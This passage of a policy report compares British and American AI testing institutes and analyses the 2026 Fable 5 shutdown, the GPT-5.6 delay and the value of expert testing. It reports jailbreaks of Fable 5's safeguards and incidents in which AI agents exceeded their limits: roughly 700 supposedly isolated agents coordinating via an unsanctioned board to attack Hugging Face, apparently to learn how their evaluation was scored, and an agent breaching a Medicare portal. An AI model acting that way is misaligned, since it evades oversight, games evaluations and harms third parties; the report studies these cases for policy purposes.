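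The staff claim is harder to check because CAISI publishes no staff number. UK AISI had "over a 100 technical staff" by the spring of 2026, according to DSIT's annual report (2026). The institute's website separately lists policy, operations and strategy teams. If Transformer compared only technical staff, CAISI would have had about 30, which is plausible given its budget, but no official document confirms it.

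### From a test result to official advice

Much of the British government's response to Mythos Preview in April 2026 went through the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises companies and the public on cyber defense. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, so one organization handles much of what the United States divides between the NSA and CISA.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that on March 30 the NCSC reported that the best public AI models could complete just over half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, though none could finish it. Models had made almost no progress eighteen months earlier. A full attempt now cost about £65.

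Anthropic announced Mythos Preview soon afterwards, and UK AISI released its findings six days later. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the testers had found it more capable at hacking than any other model they had evaluated (City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*). By then, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the financial regulator were in urgent talks with the NCSC and major banks, as The Express Tribune's *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026) reported on April 12.

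In a letter of April 15, ministers then warned the country's business leaders that new models could do work that had previously required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). According to Quinn, they cited the institute's finding that AI hacking skills were doubling every four months, faster than experts had thought, and told companies to adopt official security guidance and use the NCSC's services. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, published his own letter in the Financial Times urging organizations to raise their basic level of security (Wired-Gov, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026).

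Ministers recommended mostly familiar measures. The test results gave them a reason to send the advice to every business at once, and evidence that did not come from the company selling the model. Anthropic's own warnings might have prompted a letter anyway, and nobody has published figures on how many companies acted on it. The evidence was also soon out of date, because by July the strongest closed models were completing a 32-step simulated attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

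### Advisers with two jobs

UK AISI's senior staff have had unusually direct access to decision-makers. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in September 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. A director who has worked in an intelligence agency makes it much easier for an institute to get the agencies to act on its findings.

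The institute could still reach the prime minister in November, under new leaders. On November 29 its directors wrote to Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day his office published the letter, and he quoted it to a parliamentary committee. The directors believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham said he wanted the G20 countries to agree on an AI compact during Britain's presidency in 2027, but this is a plan for negotiations and does not yet bind any company.

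Five months earlier, American officials had told CAISI to stop publishing. But being close to a prime minister carries the same danger as being close to a president. Leung's two jobs made it easier for her to deliver bad news, but they also gave her a political employer to keep happy. DSIT has a further conflict of interest, because it promotes the AI industry as well as testing its products. It invests in British AI companies and designates "AI Growth Zones" to attract investment. Some American lawmakers want to move CAISI out of the Commerce Department for much the same reason.

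Leadership has changed in Britain too. By November, the institute's careers page described Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist. Published accounts don't explain why he left, and nothing suggests that ministers forced him out, as the White House forced out Collin Burns.

### Does Britain do the job better?

Transformer describes UK AISI as routinely finding weaknesses that other government agencies miss. Its best evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI, but not CAISI, in their safety documents. Developers have little reason to invent such credit, since each discovery is a flaw in their own product.

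The documents record only what the company and the testers were willing to publish. Some of CAISI's findings may be private or classified, and British testers also keep much of their research private. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI each named both institutes when they described their work with government testers in October 2025.

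DSIT counted more than 30 models tested by the spring of 2026, and CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations by May. The totals aren't comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations, but they do indicate that the smaller American unit has been active. Transformer itself notes that CAISI has some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended.

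Britain's institute clearly has more funding than its American counterpart, and almost certainly more staff. Its results also reach ministers and the public more reliably. It is much less clear whether British testers find more than American testers given the same model and the same number of weeks. To find out, the two institutes could separately test the same unreleased model and compare results before either told the company. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July came close, but they published a single set of findings.

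### Access that a company can refuse

No British law lets UK AISI demand access to a model. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* was still calling on a Burnham government to deliver them.

The weakness of this arrangement became clear on September 1, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American organizations had access, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TNW. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no public explanation. British officials feared that American companies were aligning themselves with the Trump administration and that frontier models would be reviewed only in Washington. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety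 review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) also describes this fear.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called any national AI strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, instead called for mandatory independent tests.

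The government answered that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). This shows that at least one American company still cooperates, but its cooperation gives officials no information about another company's model.

Even a cooperative developer may limit what testers learn. The institute says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but The Star reported that its researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained. Perhaps companies share some methods and keep the rest secret. A tester who knows little about a model's training has to infer why it behaves as it does.

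Testing models in-house also has risks. In July 2026, a model that UK AISI was testing acted against a real software project outside the test.

Britain depends on the American government as well as American companies for access to frontier models. On June 16, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of a handful of organizations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The American license requirement had taken both models offline on June 12. Early access had let British officials look for dangers in the models, but it gave British companies no right to keep using them.

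The government is spending £1.6 billion to reduce this dependence, with £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. That will be difficult, because even its new AI Biosecurity Lab combines £100 million of state money with up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for their models.

### The European Union's legal powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that Britain lacks. Through its AI Office, the Commission can request information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine companies that break the rules. To use these powers, the office has had to recruit technical specialists in competition with the same companies that outbid the British and American governments. It has about 125 staff, according to veda.ng, a personal blog and so a weak source. If that figure is about right, the office is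 not much larger than UK AISI, and some of its staff must be lawyers and administrators who enforce the law.

The EU has legal powers over AI companies, but it got access to Anthropic's newest models later than Britain did. UK AISI, which cannot fine companies, received Mythos Preview in April. The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models when the American order cut off foreign users in June, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still couldn't use.

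A law about models on the European market has less force when a developer offers its model only to a few chosen partners, most of them outside Europe. It should have more force over products that companies want to sell to Europeans, because the companies could lose those sales. A testing institute that companies trust could work alongside a regulator that can act if they stop cooperating.

### States that rely on allies' tests

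Australia has no frontier developer. Its officials met Leung when she visited in 2025, and it opened its own AI security center in 2026, modeled partly on Britain's. But in April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing. Australian officials who wanted an independent judgment of the model had to rely on what British or American testers published or shared with them.

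Using an ally's test results takes few resources and is enough for many decisions. An Australian bank runs much of the same software as a British one, so a warning about a new kind of attack applies to both. But the results cover only what the ally chose to test. A test on a simulated British company network may miss a weakness in equipment that Australian mines or water utilities use. The ally may also classify the most useful details.

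Woodward and Rogoyski argue that most countries can't solve this by training frontier models themselves. The cost of the leading models multiplies by two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run such systems. They recommend that other states negotiate guaranteed access, run models on computers they control, share resources with neighbors, train specialists and keep improving basic security. They also recommend keeping open models in reserve, since nobody can withdraw a copy that a government already holds. The best open models are Chinese, which creates a different political risk, and one of them, Kimi K3, was well behind the leading American models at hacking.

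A company that promised Australia access to a model could not deliver it if the American government refused an export license, so that government would have to guarantee access too. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, criticized the June controls because they stopped foreign governments from using the models just when allies were supposed to be using them for cyber defense.

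Smaller states can have more influence if they contribute to shared work. Greenberg reports in *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project* that Canada's institute joined a British-led £15 million fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend. A country could also offer testers with rare knowledge, such as specialists in mining equipment, in return for a chance to put its own questions to a model.

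### What others could copy

An American agency could adopt the British skills tests without waiting for Congress. If developers agreed, CAISI could also let other agencies use a model through it, as UK AISI does. Hiring foreigners would suit CAISI because most of its work is unclassified, but the United States would have to widen its narrow exceptions for noncitizens. Large technical allowances would need new pay authority and would help junior testers most.

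Other advantages depend on how Britain is governed. A British government normally controls a majority in the House of Commons, so it can publish a four-year budget and expect to carry it out, though DSIT warns that its figures are only a guide. In the United States, Congress decides spending each year and can reject what the president requests. The NCSC's place inside GCHQ would be even harder for the United States to copy, because many American companies would hesitate to report a break-in to part of the NSA.

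A president could make CAISI's chief technologist a White House adviser, as Britain did with Leung. But a new president usually replaces the White House staff, and the technologist might then lose both jobs. The CAISI post would first need career protection.

The United States could also go further than Britain, because most of the leading developers are American companies and Congress could require them to submit models for testing before release. Parliament could impose the same duty on companies that want to do business in Britain, but an American developer could respond by launching there later or not at all.

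## Do experts make decisions on AI threats faster or better?

A government can act quickly on an AI threat without knowing much about it. Officials who block a model an hour after a complaint, without checking the complaint, are guessing. A fairer measure of speed is the time from the first warning to an action based on a test or another technical check.

Quality is harder to measure than speed. Officials decide well if they act against the right threat, choose a measure in proportion to it, and rarely have to reverse themselves. A reversal counts against them only if they could have known at the start what later changed their minds. Lifting a temporary ban because a company has fixed the problem doesn't count against them, since that is how such a ban should end.

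### What a test is worth

Suppose a company has released a model and an official must decide whether to leave it available. The numbers here are invented. The model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. Leaving a dangerous model available causes a loss of 100. Blocking a safe one causes a loss of 30, because customers lose a useful product and defenders lose a tool. The other outcomes cause no loss.

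| Choice | Loss if the model is dangerous | Loss if the model is safe | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it available | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Block it | 0 | 30 | 24 |
| Follow a test that is right 90% of the time | 10 | 3 | 4.4 |

Without a test, the official should leave the model available, since the expected loss is 20, compared with 24 for blocking it. The choice is close, though, because blocking becomes better once the chance of danger exceeds 30/130, or about 23 percent.

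The test misses a tenth of dangerous models, for an average loss of 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, and wrongly flags a tenth of safe ones, which adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.4. The total is 4.4, compared with 20 without testing, so testing is worthwhile as long as the loss from delay is less than 15.6. Leaving delay aside, even a mediocre test helps. If a test is right with probability a, the average loss is 44 × (1 − a), which is below 20 whenever a is above about 55 percent.

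The harm from delay depends on whether the model stays available during the test. Suppose the test takes a week and a dangerous model would do half its damage in that week. If the model stays available, the average loss is 10 during the test, then 1 from dangerous models that the test misses and 2.4 from false alarms, or 13.4 in all. If the official suspends the model for the week, the average loss from the test's errors is 4.4. If suspending a safe model causes a loss of 3, and the chance that the model is safe is 0.8, suspension adds an average of 2.4, for a total of 6.8.

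A short suspension can therefore make sense before the experts have finished, even when the model is probably safe. In this example, suspending the model is better than leaving it available if the harm from suspending a safe model is less than about 11. Taking a popular product away from everyone for weeks could easily do more harm than that.

### The directive of June 12

Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Only selected cyber defenders could use Mythos 5.

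Some officials already distrusted Anthropic by then. The administration had approved the company's list of 111 organizations that would get access to its earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. The White House threatened export controls over this, Axios reported in *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company cut the firm off without needing the threat. According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

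The warning that led to the order came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the company promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He added that the hacking abilities of every company's leading models worried him.

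This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would make the warning less accidental. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

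The government and Anthropic give very different accounts of Friday, June 12. In the government's account, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to act. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Officials said they had told the company that this release would be the first test of the president's June 2 order on frontier models. One of them blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

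Anthropic said it had told the government about the release in advance and received explicit approval. A source at the company said officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a "national security threat" without any details. People close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything or that its executives had been hard to reach. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and didn't give specific details of the concern either, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

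Both accounts may be partly true. Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same things. Officials who had asked for a fix or a withdrawal could easily have heard that as a refusal.

Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals covered by the license requirement, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. A US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Amodei called Lutnick that night to say the order meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

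### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic sets Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A minor bypass allows an answer to a request within that margin, such as help with routine debugging. A narrow harmful bypass allows help with a specific dangerous task, and a universal one allows help with a whole class of them. Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor.

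In its first statement, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added on June 30 that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But the company said all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

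Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research at Anthropic's request, agreed that the bypass wasn't dangerous. She said the researchers had used a manual, multi-step process to get scripts for testing repairs, which defenders need every day, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Dozens of other experts signed an open letter against the order, arguing that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so.

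The US government had access to better evidence of danger from Britain. Xander Davies of UK AISI wrote on June 9 that his team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal bypass. Within hours of getting access, the testers had obtained malicious answers to single questions. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that after two more days they could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps with software tools. Nobody has shown that this work influenced the American order.

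The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes a simpler case for intervention. Anthropic itself had decided that Mythos 5 was too dangerous to release to the public, and if people could easily remove Fable 5's safeguards, they would have something close to Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus made a similar point about the company's publicity. In the worked example, an official would be right to block the model if the company's own warnings raised her estimate of the danger from 20 to 25 percent.

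The argument depends on how easily someone could remove the safeguards. Amazon's technique, as Moussouris and Anthropic describe it, did not come close to removing them. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, but the government has published nothing to support this. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right about Amazon's finding, and the government had some reason to worry about what a more determined team might find.

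This assessment would change if the administration had a second motive. According to a person cited by Albergotti (2026) in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, the administration acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, so investigators could have checked its records for signs of such use.

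### Who advised on the order

Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. According to a Politico report relayed by Transformer, the officials who took part in the White House's discussions were Bessent, Lutnick, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the Commerce Department's export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler, and three White House aides. Nobody on the list worked for CAISI, although its director, Chris Fall, had reportedly briefed officials or received a briefing on the model's abilities. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic three days after the order.

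Besides CAISI's apparent test a few days earlier, the government ran its own tests once it was clear that Amazon's concern needed attention, according to the US official. The official didn't say when the tests took place or who ran them. If they came before the letter, the decision had more technical support than outsiders could see. But CAISI reportedly lacked influence, which suggests that any such support mattered less than the calls from executives.

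The people advising the president also disagreed about who should be in charge. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Cairncross's head of policy and the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan were both about to leave.

The legal tool was quick but poorly suited to the problem. The Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs an export license for activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used these letters to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security. The Anthropic order was far broader. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said it was "on very shaky legal ground", partly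 because the rules weren't written for models that people use over the internet.

The order also hurt the government's own defenders. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to two people cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). A US official said the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had depended on Anthropic's program for selected defenders. Someone who knew how the NSA got access could have asked for an exception before Lutnick signed the letter.

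### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday, June 14. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, and the controls stayed in place. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, became more involved and went through the model's behavior under stress line by line with government specialists.

The company thought it had solved the problem. According to the US official, CAISI and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough, which led to further fixes. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" because the work had "yielded significant progress" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

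The main technical change was a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That seems to conflict with CAISI's rejection of the first fixes, though safeguards can be strong overall and still have a specific weakness. CAISI has not published its own assessment.

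Lutnick's letter also recorded what Anthropic had promised in return: it would search for security risks and deal with them, tell officials about any malicious activity it found, and contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organizations. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance security-related abilities, staff to work beside its testers, and computing power for their tests. Lutnick said publicly that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. That explanation gives other companies little idea of what they would have to do.

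The government issued an order about a day after Jassy's warning. It took 15 days to first relax the controls and 19 to lift them, and these were the first steps that clearly followed technical work by CAISI and the NSA. Judged by when the government took informed action, the response was much slower than it looked on June 12.

### What experts could have changed in June

The most useful check would have been to give the same task to weaker models. Anthropic had done at least some of this by the evening of June 12, when it said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed the same ability. CAISI, which had no stake in the result, could have repeated the comparison. If GPT-5.5 could already do everything in Amazon's report, taking Fable 5 offline would have done little to stop attackers.

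Anthropic has proposed judging a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone else could find it. Amazon's technique would rate as less serious on the first measure, according to Anthropic's tests, and probably on the third, since Moussouris described several manual steps. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that makes its own incident look minor. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale, but government testers should also have a say in what counts as serious.

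Experts could also have suggested a quick repair as a third choice. If, in the worked example, the repair causes a loss of 5 and removes nine-tenths of the danger, the average loss is 5 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 7, far lower than from leaving the model alone or blocking it. But the repair has to be possible. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible for any current model. A tester could have told them to ask for something Anthropic could deliver.

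Better experts would not have helped if nobody had told them about the problem. The government heard about Amazon's finding from a chief executive who, by one account, happened to be on the phone. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that President Biden's 2023 order created a way for the Commerce Department to collect the results of companies' own attempts to break their models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A similar reporting requirement could have brought reports like Amazon's to CAISI in writing, with evidence.

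A duty to share information with the government might matter more now than before June. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could make companies less forthcoming. Anthropic lost 19 days of business because of Amazon's report, so the next company to find a flaw in its own model has a reason not to report it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* suggests that government review of a model should not depend on what companies volunteer. It also proposes that the Commerce Department be allowed to restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI, and that emergency orders expire after 30 days unless officials renew them with new evidence.

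The 30-day limit would not have ended the June order sooner. The written finding would have mattered more, because before Anthropic shut the models down, someone would have had to explain what Amazon's technique could do.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a similar model ready two weeks after the Anthropic order. The offices of Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asked it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

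OpenAI agreed and opened a preview on June 26. It sent officials the names of customers, and the officials gave feedback on who should have access. CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios. On July 7, the company announced that it would release the model to the public on July 9.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
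| Government steps in | Three days after release | Before release |
| First measure | License required for all foreign nationals | Request for a limited preview |
| Users in the meantime | None for two weeks, then selected Mythos 5 users | Partners approved by the government |
| Time until general access | 19 days offline | 13 days after the preview began |
| Technical staff in Washington | After the shutdown | During the preview |

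The second case looks better on almost every measure. Nobody lost a product they were already using, the restriction was narrower, and the tests came before general release. The delay may also have done OpenAI little harm, because the company was already planning two more weeks of human testing when the preview began, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

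Expertise explains only part of the improvement. OpenAI had been showing the government its plans since before the Anthropic order, had just seen a competitor lose its best models, and was on better terms with the administration. Transformer considers CAISI's part in both decisions peripheral. Axios reports that CAISI did the testing, but the two accounts are compatible because the officials who asked for the delay worked elsewhere.

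It is also hard to tell whether the tests changed anything. Axios's account doesn't mention a flaw that CAISI found or a safeguard that OpenAI strengthened as a result. OpenAI had found in its own tests that the model could discover the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but couldn't produce a working one. If CAISI only confirmed this, the delay provided reassurance, which is useful, but less so than finding a hidden danger.

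The White House and OpenAI disagree about whether the government made a decision. A White House official told Axios that the timing of releases rests "entirely with the companies" and that they didn't need permission. OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request and didn't want this to become the normal process. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the result an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules. Without a recorded decision, nobody can later check whether officials decided correctly.

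### Warnings that come too late

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during one of its cybersecurity evaluations, its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for other developers.

Experts were valuable in explaining the attack afterwards. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the evaluation was scored. METR's explanation would lead an official to examine the design of OpenAI's tests, whereas she might have suspected a foreign government if she had seen only the break-in.

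Someone who knew how such agents behave might also have spotted the weak isolation beforehand, but only if they worked at OpenAI or had access to its plans for the evaluation. CAISI's agreements cover tests of models, but nothing suggests that its staff were watching this test.

The day after the disclosure, Representative Jay Obernolte told a House hearing that the incident "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", FedScoop reported, and renewed his call for a larger budget. More money would pay for people who could investigate such an attack, but giving them the right to hear about it would take a law or a binding agreement. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A lawsuit can punish a company for poor precautions, but it comes far too late to help contain an attack.

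In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Depending on the exact dates, the government lost between about nine and seventeen weeks. More AI specialists in Canberra would not have shortened the wait for OpenAI's report. Ordinary security staff might have noticed the breach themselves if the portal kept good records of who used it and someone was checking them. An AI specialist would then have been useful for working out whether a person had directed the agent and whether it was likely to try again.

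A duty to report a breach within, say, 72 hours of discovery would help only if the company discovered it. If OpenAI itself didn't notice the breach until September, the duty would have barely shortened the delay, but if the company knew in June, the duty would have prevented most of it. Companies therefore also need to monitor what their agents do. Governments need someone who can understand the reports, since a rule that produces hundreds of vague notices a month could make the important one easy to miss.

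In the worked example, a perfect test has no value if the result comes after all the damage is done. The Medicare breach seems to have done little harm, so the lost weeks probably made little difference. But the same delay would have given an agent that was copying patients' records weeks to continue.

### What crisis exercises can show

Real cases can't establish how much experts help, because nobody can repeat the June 12 discussions with CAISI's director included. Crisis exercises provide better evidence, since organizers can give the same emergency to more than one group.

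RAND has run a series of exercises called Infinite Potential, in which players act as senior American officials during an AI crisis. In one scenario, they face a large cyberattack without knowing whether people or AI systems are behind it. Exercises like this can show which questions officials ask first and where they get stuck for lack of an answer, and can expose missing contact details and unclear responsibilities. But organizers can't measure how much AI specialists improve the result unless they run the same scenario with and without them.

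*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines whether the federal government could detect, prevent and respond to three hypothetical threats: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights, and users getting around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The third scenario anticipated part of the Fable 5 dispute by two years, although the concern in June was hacking rather than biological weapons. Such scenarios are useful for finding gaps in a government's plans, but the paper didn't study decisions by real officials, so it can't show that experts make those decisions faster or better.

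A stronger exercise would be fairly cheap. Organizers could recruit 20 teams of former officials and give each the same report of a bypass. Half the teams would have a model tester with a laptop and access to several models. In some versions the bypass would be trivial, and in others it would unlock the model's full hacking abilities. The organizers would time each team's first informed action and record whether it blocked the dangerous version and left the harmless one alone. With only ten teams in each group, the exercise would miss small differences, but it would probably detect an effect as large as the one in the worked example.

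Even this would leave out much of what mattered in June. Players know that the emergency isn't real, and they aren't angry with the company. An exercise could include a hostile chief executive or an impatient president, but the players would only be acting out the conflict.

### Disagreement, delay and advice that leaders ignore

Experts often disagree, and an official who gets opposite answers may feel no better informed. In June, though, the specialists disagreed less about what the model had done than about what to call it. Amazon called it a way around the safeguards, while Moussouris called it normal defensive work. A tester could establish what the model had done, but someone else had to decide how much help to attackers was acceptable in a product that defenders also need.

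In the worked example, two testers who are each right 90 percent of the time, and who make independent mistakes, disagree 18 percent of the time. When they disagree, the official's estimate of the chance of danger returns to the original 20 percent. Adding the second tester therefore reduces the average loss only from 4.4 to about 4.0. Adding a third tester to settle disagreements reduces the loss to about 1.2. In practice the gain would be smaller, because testers who use the same tasks tend to make the same mistakes.

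Time is a more serious problem, because a full evaluation can't fit into 90 minutes, and even CAISI's quick assessment of Kimi K3 took about a week. An official who suspects that attackers are already using a bypass may have to act before the evaluation is done. But she can ask for a few quick checks that day, such as whether weaker models can do the same thing, and choose a suspension that ends soon unless fuller tests support it. The government avoided much of this problem with GPT-5.6 because it saw the model before the public did.

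Leaders may also ignore good advice. If an official follows the test half the time and otherwise leaves the model available, the average loss in the example rises from 4.4 to 12.2. That is still below the loss of 20 from always leaving the model available, but most of the gain from better testers would disappear if she rarely followed their advice.

Senior officials can also misunderstand the advice they get. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defense editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that this was an authorized security test of internal networks. Warner is the top Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees the director, who is responsible for deciding which models are dangerously good at hacking. If these two can leave a conversation with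 such different ideas of what a model did, a busy cabinet secretary can too.

Politics made it harder for officials to listen to testers in June. One person familiar with the administration's thinking said that, if perfect safeguards proved impossible, a change in Anthropic's attitude might be enough to solve the problem. The company could not have used a test to confirm that it had met that standard. Still, officials did listen to testers once the talks became technical. CAISI and the NSA rejected the company's first fixes, and agency heads gradually approved the later ones. Testers had much more influence when the government needed a reason to let the models return than when it was deciding whether to take them away.
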